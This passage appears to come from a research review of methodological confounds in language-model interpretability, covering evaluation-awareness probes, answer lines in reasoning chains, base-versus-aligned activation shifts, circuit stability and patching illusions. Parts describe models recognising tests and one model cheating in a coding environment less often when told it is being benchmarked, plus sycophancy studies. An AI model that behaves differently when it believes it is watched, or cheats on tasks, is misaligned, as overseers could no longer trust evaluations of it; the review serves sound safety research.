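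In March 2026, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect the purpose of a prompt or its format. The four groups of prompts were:

| | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks | Opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogues for testing reasoning |
| Ordinary use | Chat requests that another model rewrote as benchmark questions | Chat requests as users wrote them |

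Devbunova trained probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from benchmark tests and free-form chat requests, which is the confounded comparison. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, they classified these shares of prompts as tests:

| Probe | Benchmark tests | Free-form tests | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
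|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe therefore gave false alarms on nearly all the ordinary requests in benchmark format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training groups, so length is an unlikely explanation. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, caused almost no false alarms, so the template is a more likely cause than formal language. Results were similar in the other layers tested.

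Paired training cut the false alarms from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the model contains a signal about context, which a probe can learn once format stops predicting the label. But the probe may have learned where the prompts came from. Every ordinary prompt, including the rewritten ones, began as a request in the same chat collection, and every free-form test came from MuTual. Nothing in the opening line of a dialogue indicates that it is part of a test, so when the probe identifies all of these lines as tests, it is probably responding to their topics or style.

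Another result supports this suspicion. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests written for testing models, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Training the probes on some sources and testing them on others, in all four cells, would show how much of the paired probe's success depends on the source. The experiment also covers only one model and only linear probes.

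*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) used the same four groups in a behavioural experiment that asked models to say which prompts were tests. The paper cites Devbunova's paired training but does not repeat it. Across 32 model runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed set, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models recognised over 90% of the benchmark-format tests, but they also labelled nearly all the ordinary requests in that format as tests.

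Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal signal that does not depend on format. They trained probes on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, then tested them on reworded versions. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where rewording reduced Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 34%. The probes therefore tolerate rewording, but they may depend on the difference between the dataset's tests, which are artificial multiple-choice questions, and its other prompts, which are real user requests. Rewording can leave that difference in place.

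They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction meant to represent evaluation. This changed behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors of matched size did not, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Yet when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models in plain words that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points. If the direction represented being tested, the two interventions should usually change compliance in the same way. A direction built only from layout differences would be a more informative control than a random vector.

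### Directions that depend on their wording

Researchers who keep the task text fixed must still choose the words that present it as a test. Noël (August 2026) measured how much this choice matters in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The study paired each of six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, kept the task text identical, and built a probe direction from each of the 36 pairs.

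Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to one of the two framings. Averaging directions over many wordings would bring out the common part, but that part could still include anything all six test framings share, such as a more formal register.

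The wording also determined what the probes suggested about model size. Noël scored each model by the field's usual statistic:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer

Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Three wordings with the same test framing, which differed only in how they described ordinary use, gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A researcher who tried only one of these three could have concluded that test awareness increases with model size, decreases with it, or is unrelated to it.

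Chance can easily distort correlations over four models, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël split the test questions in half. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

To work out how many wordings a comparison between models needs, Noël used a formula from psychological measurement:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_wording/k + V_items/n + V_rest/(k × n))

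V_model is the variance due to real differences between models. V_wording and V_items are the variance that arises because models respond differently to different wordings and different test questions, and V_rest is the remaining variance. The study uses k wordings and n sets of questions. With one of each, as is usual, reliability was 0.018 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding questions alone could raise it to at most 0.021, while adding wordings alone could raise it to 0.541. About nine wordings would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80, but only if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

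Any direction that reflects format can also do well on the questions used for scoring, because the two classes use different words. Noël used the same 400 questions as Nayan and colleagues. A classifier that only counted words separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, using cues such as "choices" for tests and "write" for ordinary requests.

Taking the largest absolute value across 24 or more layers also gives meaningless directions a high score. Noël randomly chose which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other before averaging, which removes any consistent difference between "Yes" and "No" answers. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of another study's published scores. These scores are therefore poor evidence that models have evaluation awareness, though this doesn't show that models lack it.

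Matching the wording of the training pairs doesn't rule out an effect of format if the scoring prompts differ in format. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs that contrasted "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models, the best layer separated real chats from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7, but differences in format could have helped separate the two groups.

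Their steering results avoid that problem, because all the prompts came from MASK. In three models, pushing the activations towards the evaluator side made the models write more about being tested. In one of them, Olmo3-7B, the average rose by at most about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. This is evidence that the direction affects what models write. However, the direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it may just make the models more likely to bring up evaluation.

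*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predicted when a model would output a special marker. Directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks, and the best trained probe reached 0.661. One of the directions scored 0.931 on a single benchmark and would have looked successful if that benchmark had been the only one tested.

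### When format is the model's own clue

Format can confound a study and still be a useful clue that the model is being tested, because real benchmarks have recognisable layouts. If the model uses this clue, the layout affects its internal representation of being tested, which then affects its behaviour, so format is the start of the causal chain rather than an unrelated cause. Devbunova counts a chat request in benchmark format as a false alarm because of where the request came from, but a model that took it for a test would be making a reasonable guess.

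Small models often cite format when asked how they can tell a test from ordinary use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as one or the other and explain their choice. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial-looking details. The share was about 60% in models with around 12 billion parameters, which more often recognised a particular benchmark or reasoned about the question's purpose.

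A model's explanation may not match its internal computation, so Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total estimated contribution in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The smaller model may rely more on a few formatting cues, but it could also be relying on a few meaningful words.

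Behavioural comparisons are cleaner when only one sentence of the prompt changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment deliberately built to allow cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

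These results are tentative and come from one environment, but the task's layout stayed the same, so a difference between multiple-choice and chat prompts can't explain them. They show that Fable 5.2 responds when a prompt openly announces a test, but not whether it infers one from an ordinary-looking prompt. Adding an equally long line about something else instead would show how much of the drop comes from adding any line at all.

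To find out whether format changes behaviour by making the model represent that it is being tested, researchers could put an ordinary request into benchmark format while holding the activation along a candidate direction at its original value. If the change in behaviour disappeared, the direction would mediate the effect. But it might represent "this is multiple choice" rather than "this is a test". If it represents a test, a plainly worded announcement of a test in free-form text should also change the activation along it.

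### Where the answer appears in a reasoning chain

Format can also mislead researchers about which steps in a written solution matter. In a corruption study, they add errors to one part of a worked solution, give the whole solution to a model and measure how much its accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model relies on that part. But many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last part changes the stated answer as well as the final reasoning.

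Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the effect of the answer line from that of the final reasoning steps. When solutions to grade-school maths problems kept their answer line, corrupting the last third reduced Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce it. After Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third reduced it slightly more. Most of the original effect therefore came from the answer line, although the first experiment alone would suggest that the final reasoning steps are crucial.

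Garcia also crossed the correctness of the reasoning with that of the answer line. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 99% | 5% |

The answer line has the larger effect, but the models also use the reasoning. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger one. Garcia's figure of only 1 to 5 points for the effect of correct reasoning applies only when the answer line is correct and accuracy is already near its maximum.

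The reverse experiment added an answer line to 60 artificial problems whose solutions had none. A correct line raised accuracy from 16.7% to 56.7%. When the line stated a wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 37 of 60 trials (61.7%) and never gave the correct one. The model could solve few of these problems without an answer line, so it had little basis for rejecting a stated answer. But in another test, on 200 grade-school problems, accuracy was 58% with no answer line, and the model still followed a wrong one 87% of the time, so it must often have done so on problems it could have solved.

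The position of text in a prompt affects a model's answer, as does its content. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B a wrong answer either as the last step or in a header before the question. The model followed the wrong answer in 59% of trials when it was the last step and in 2% when it was in the header.

This result also casts doubt on Garcia's explanation for why the same model's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% when Garcia replaced the answer line with "The calculation above gives the result". Garcia attributes the fall to losing the stated answer, but accuracy was 94% with the wrong answer in the header, when the solution had no correct answer line either. The replacement sentence itself is therefore a more likely cause. Removing one format effect can easily introduce another, as when an earlier replacement ending with "Let me verify this computation" made the model give 94 of 100 answers with the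 wrong sign.

Larger models are less likely to follow a wrong last line. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The tendency also concerns how models read a finished solution, where they may rely mainly on the last line, rather than how they write one. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own solutions and asked for the answer, accuracy was 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end, so the steps evidently helped the model reach its answer.

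Activation patching can have the same problem, since the activations that Dura and colleagues copied may have included the answer. Comparing patches from solutions with and without an answer line would test this.

### Comparing a base model with its aligned version

Prompt format can also confound studies of what alignment training changes inside a model. This training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The assistant normally receives prompts in a chat template, with special tokens marking each turn, while the base model receives plain text. The difference between the two models' activations therefore reflects both the training and the template.

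Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, published a method for separating them in May 2026. Let A be the aligned model's activation for a prompt and B the base model's, with "chat" or "raw" showing whether the prompt has the template. The method compares four differences:

| Difference | Formula | What it mainly contains |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A(chat) − B(raw) | Training and template |
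| Template-controlled | A(chat) − B(chat) | Training |
| Within the aligned model | A(chat) − A(raw) | Template |
| Difference-in-differences | [A(chat) − B(chat)] for a harmful request − average of [A(chat) − B(chat)] over harmless requests | Training effects specific to harmful requests |

Adding and subtracting B(chat) shows what the template control removes:

A(chat) − B(raw) = [A(chat) − B(chat)] + [B(chat) − B(raw)]

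The second bracket is the template's effect on the base model. The first still contains everything that training changed, such as a general shift towards answering as an assistant. If training shifts all requests by g and harmful ones by an extra r, and the template shifts the base model by t, then the naive difference for a harmful request is g + r + t and the template-controlled difference is g + r. The template-controlled difference for a harmless request is g, and subtracting this from g + r leaves r, the part specific to harmful requests.

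Nakamura applied this to three pairs of models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and the activation at the last prompt token. Nakamura measured the effective rank of the differences, which is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of their total squared size. Another measure was the cosine between the strongest of these directions and the refusal direction, which earlier research defined as the aligned model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones.

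| Model | Effective rank, naive | Effective rank, template-controlled | Cosine, naive | Cosine, template-controlled | Cosine, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Using the same template for both models reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Much of the reduction probably comes from the position of the activation. A chat prompt usually ends with the same template token every time, but a raw prompt ends with the last word or punctuation mark of the request, so the naive difference includes variation between those endings.

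Most of the template-controlled difference is a single shift common to all the harmful requests. After Nakamura removed this average shift, the rank rose to between 76 and 80, so a low rank doesn't mean that training changed only a dozen things.

The rise in the cosine looks like independent confirmation that the last subtraction finds the refusal direction, but some of it follows from the definitions. Averaging the difference-in-differences over the harmful requests gives

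(A_harmful − A_harmless) − (B_harmful − B_harmless)

where each term is an average activation under the chat template. The first bracket is the refusal direction itself. If the base model distinguishes only weakly between the two kinds of request, the result has to be close to that direction. Repeating the calculation with two harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, would show how high the cosine gets when refusal is not involved.

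Nakamura also removed the three strongest template-controlled directions from the middle layers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. The template-controlled directions therefore affect refusal, at least in Gemma and Qwen. But Nakamura did not remove the direction found by difference-in-differences, so the test doesn't show that the final subtraction improves on the template control. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for keywords and checked this method with another language model only for Llama. In Gemma and Qwen, some of the drop could come from the models producing damaged text that contains no refusal phrases.

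Giving both models the same template has its own drawback, because the base model may not be able to process it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts. B(chat) can then reflect the base model's failure to handle unfamiliar tokens, and subtracting it makes that failure part of the estimated effect of training.

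*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead kept the template for the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, left it out for the base version and matched the phrasing of the prompts. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest heads in the earlier layers and nine of ten in the later ones. The aligned model's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model, but the template may account for some of that increase, since only the aligned model used it.

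*As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, runs both models with and without the template, which makes it possible to check whether the template changes the measured effect of training. That effect is A(chat) − B(chat) with the template and A(raw) − B(raw) without it. If the two differences agree, the template hardly matters. If they don't, the gap between them is the interaction between training and format, and neither difference alone describes what training changed. Nakamura collected activations for all four combinations, but none of the four published differences uses A(raw) − B(raw).

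## How stable and valid the attributions are

An attribution is a claim that certain components carry an effect. Even without the confounders described above, researchers may get a different list of components when they repeat the analysis on new prompts. They may also get the same wrong list every time because the intervention makes the model compute its answer in an unusual way, so a stable attribution still needs evidence that it is valid.

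### Repeating the analysis

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have ten connections each and share six, the index is 6 / (10 + 10 − 6) = 0.43. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no connections in common to 1 for identical circuits. Differences in size also lower the index, so a circuit of five connections contained in a circuit of ten scores only 0.5.

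*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released October 2025) measured how much circuits change between repetitions. The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the names task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt. It found most of the circuits with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier.

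| What changed between repetitions | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from a similar source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

A bootstrap sample draws from the original prompts with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of them. Having fewer distinct prompts probably explains part of the low overlap. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb prompts. The table is therefore weak evidence that circuits change less when prompts are reworded than when they are resampled.

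Much of the instability arises because a connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues patched each connection in GPT-2 small directly, this variation was typically about half the size of the connection's average effect. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the researcher still has to choose a cutoff score for including connections in the circuit, and connections that score close to the cutoff can easily fall on either side of it.

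Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method's settings. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task about years. The first row is the median circuit, which serves as the reference. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the circuits' sizes and overlaps.

| Gradient method | Scores combined by | Replacement value | Connections | Shared with the reference | Overlap | Disagreement with the model |
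|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Other prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Simple gradient | Sum | Other prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Sum | Other prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Median | Other prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |

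The overlap of 0.086 is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since a circuit of 10 connections can't score above 10/28 = 0.36 against one of 28. The 16-connection circuit in the second row has an overlap of only 0.571 with the reference circuit, even though it lies entirely inside it. But size doesn't explain the low overlap in the fifth row, where a circuit of 17 connections shares only 4 with the reference and matches the model's output about as often as the reference does. So quite different circuits can do about equally well on this measure, and a researcher who tried only one setting would not know that the others existed.

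High overlap doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's outputs either. On the verb task, the same model's circuits all overlapped the median circuit by at least 0.53, yet their outputs differed from the model's on 73% to 76% of prompts. Some differences may be harmless, such as a different verb in the correct form.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Researchers who store every connection's score for every prompt can compute this overlap with little extra compute, by averaging the stored scores again for each sample.

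### A more stable estimate

Some of the instability is a fault of the estimate. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced part of it to how EAP-IG uses gradients, in a study from June 2026 (Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*). EAP-IG averages the gradient over equal steps between the two prompts, which gives every step the same weight, even if most of the activation's change happens in one of them. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

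EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at the step × change in activation during the step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second. The output stays constant until the activation reaches 3, then rises by 2 for each further unit, so the true change in output is 2. The gradients at the start of the two steps are 0 and 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

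The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each set in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits found by CEAP overlapped more than those found by EAP-IG or about as much, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The higher overlap therefore doesn't come from consistently choosing irrelevant connections.

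### Do different templates use different circuits?

The differences between templates remained with a better estimate. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them all. On the verb task in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

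This looks like a real difference in computation. If the method were just noisy, two prompts with the same template would also produce very different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support because its method uses a single ordinary run of the model and no patching. The method traces the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. On the names task, the circuits clustered clearly by prompt structure, and heads in different clusters received different signals, corresponding to different ways of identifying the correct name.

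They also compared four languages and found that the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. Two formats can therefore use the same heads in different mechanisms. Opiełka and colleagues similarly found that heads important in every format could still produce very different outputs in each.

If templates use different circuits, averaging attribution scores across them can mislead. For example, if one connection scores 1.0 in the first template and 0 in the second, another scores 0 and 1.0, and a third scores 0.6 in both, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The third connection ranks highest, although it is not the most important in either template. Studies of format should therefore find the circuit for each format separately before looking for what the circuits share.

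Template specificity also limits how researchers can use a circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit that should encourage plural verbs, patched it in another prompt, and made singular verbs more likely. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are effectively unlimited possible templates. This goes too far, because countless templates could share a few circuits, as the two groups on the verb task suggest. Their evidence for template-specific circuits in ordinary models also comes from two models with fewer than 200 million parameters.

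Researchers tested whether models trained so that most of their weights are zero use the same circuit for all prompt templates. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between templates' circuits, but overlap between the circuits for two unrelated coding tasks rose by a similar amount. The sparser models may therefore have used the same few components for everything.

### Scores that depend on the replacement value

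An experimenter who removes a component's normal output has to replace it with something. Mueller and colleagues point out that inserting a value from another prompt, a constant or random noise can each reveal different kinds of component. In the table of settings above, changing only the replacement value from an overall average to an average at each position left just 14 connections in common with the reference circuit. The share of prompts on which the circuit gave a different answer from the model rose from 19% to 41%.

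The choice of what replaces a head's output matters particularly for format. An average over prompts with lettered options still contains the signal to answer with a letter. If a head only sends that signal, replacing its output with the average will have almost no effect, and the head will look unimportant. Replacing it with the head's output from a prompt in another format would show the head's effect.

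Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's token vectors at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and found that different amplitudes led to different circuits. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that a circuit that reproduces a model's average behaviour can still score very badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues show that many of the worst scores come from dividing by a small number, which also makes recovery scores unstable. They measure a circuit's error as the distance between 1 and its faithfulness, which is the recovery score for the whole circuit. For one prompt, the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting the undivided difference between the circuit's output and the model's, particularly for questions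 where the format barely changes the answer.

### Activations that the model never produces

Patching assumes that the model processes the altered activations much as it processes ordinary ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows geometrically why this assumption can fail. Suppose a model's ordinary activations for some class of prompts fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt's activation is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle, even though both original activations were ordinary.

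The researchers also built a small network to show how such a vector can give a misleading result. The network adds up the activations of three hidden units and classifies an input as A if the total is positive and B if it is zero. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. The researchers then added the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs, as in steering. The network classified both as A, but for one of them the entire total came from the third unit, so that result doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

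In real language models, Grant and colleagues found that steering with average differences, sparse autoencoders and trained subspaces all produced activations that differed measurably from ordinary ones. The results of those methods can still be correct, because a difference doesn't undermine a claim about the answer if it has no effect on later layers. But a difference that doesn't affect the answer in the prompts a researcher tests may change it in others.

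In a model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small training penalty for moving away from ordinary activations brought the patched vectors closer to ordinary ones without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial task, subspaces trained with a version of the penalty also worked better on new classes. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

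Experiments on format can't entirely avoid unusual combinations of activations, because the indirect effect is defined by a mixed run, Y(a, M(b)), that the model never produces on its own. The mismatch is probably small when the formats differ only in a bracket and much larger when worked examples replace an instruction. Comparing the activations after the patch with ordinary ones from both formats would show how large it is.

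### Compensation by later layers

In disruption tests, backup components can make an important component look minor. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original answer.

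Two things happened after they removed an attention layer. Another attention layer often contributed more than before. For instance, removing layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. An invented example shows how these responses combine:

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Ordinary run | Attention layer removed |
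|---|---|---|
| Attention layer under study | +2.0 | 0 |
| Backup attention layer | 0 | +0.8 |
| Late MLP layer | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | +1.2 | +0.6 |

The layer contributed 2.0, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.6, so the later layers made up for 70% of its contribution. McGrath and colleagues estimated roughly this share for the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Earlier researchers suspected that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

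The 0.6 correctly measures how much the output would change if the layer's activation changed, but it badly underestimates the layer's contribution in the ordinary run. Studies that rank components by ablation can therefore miss the component that normally produces an effect. Researchers could detect the compensation by also measuring each component's direct contribution, or by holding the later components at their ordinary values.

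A similar process happens without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers added vectors that pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When they scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

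Corrections were especially common at line breaks, brackets and other punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers, while the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6. Format changes often involve these tokens, so the next layer may partly undo a format signal that looks strong in one layer's output. GPT-2 did not show the pattern. Researchers have tested many patching methods on GPT-2, and those tests can't show how well the methods work when a model makes these corrections.

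### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Compensation can hide a real cause, while patching a direction can produce an effect where the model normally has none. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values and combines them:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

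output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first value changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the researchers call it dormant. Only the third transmits the input's effect to the output.

Now take a target input of 1 and a source input of 5, with hidden values (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two values changes the target's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the source input. But the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The output changed because patching along this direction turned the difference in the first value into a change in the second, from 0 to 2.

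The researchers looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small on the names task. They trained directions to reverse the model's information about which name comes first, so that the model would choose the wrong name. In the table, 100% means that the patch erased the average preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector of an MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
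| Trained direction in that vector | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the layer's next matrix multiplication maps to zero. Removing it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, as expected from a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues think it really carries the name's position.

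In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method for training directions, object to calling such results illusions. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied templates.) They apply the same test to the third hidden value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching it without its disconnected part raises the output only to 1.8. A sound direction can therefore fail the test. They also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing.

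The reply shows that a drop after removing the disconnected part isn't enough to prove a dormant pathway. The 4.2% figure is less persuasive, because the answer may change only when several components change together, and a 46.7% shift in the preference is large for one component. Neither point explains why patching a single direction had a large effect when patching the entire MLP vector slightly helped the correct name.

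Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a general explanation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the whole = effect of the chosen part + effect of the rest

A part of the vector can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. For the MLP layer, the rest would contribute roughly −8 − 46.7 = −54.7 percentage points. Training a direction to produce the largest possible effect favours parts whose effects the rest of the vector normally cancels. By this standard, the effect of the direction in the residual stream is also somewhat inflated, since it is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

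In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction just before the output, trained in the usual way, had three times the effect of replacing the whole prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, so that the direction had to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. Inside the networks, directions trained in the usual way also had effects at places where patching the whole vector had no significant effect.

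Patching the whole vector is therefore a useful reference for any trained direction when both patches should produce the same answer. The MIB experiments on option positions are different because their aim was to transfer the position without the symbol. Patching the whole vector transfers both, so the trained subspace could legitimately score higher.

### Opinion heads that recur across formats

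Some attributions remain stable when the format changes. In September 2026, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The researchers copied each attention head's output at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

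As a control, they swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct letter without stating any opinion. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both tests, so they probably retrieve answers in general. A few earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Disabling a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion.

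The researchers then repeated the head-by-head patching in four other settings:

| Setting | Top ten early heads shared with the original | Correlation across all early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia question, with a wrong answer in words | 8 | 0.85 |
| Wrong letter suggested after the model has already answered | 8 | 0.73 |
| Wrong option described without using its words | 8 | 0.86 |
| "Are you sure?", with no other answer suggested | 4 | 0.27 |

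Two random lists of ten from the 544 early heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. The free-form result shows that the heads don't depend on answer letters. The result with descriptions makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, because the opinion "the lightest and most abundant element" doesn't contain the word "hydrogen".

The last row shows that the method does not always pick out the same highly active heads. Several heads became important only when the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer. Probes could read the model's original correct answer from some of them, and the researchers propose that these heads suppress it.

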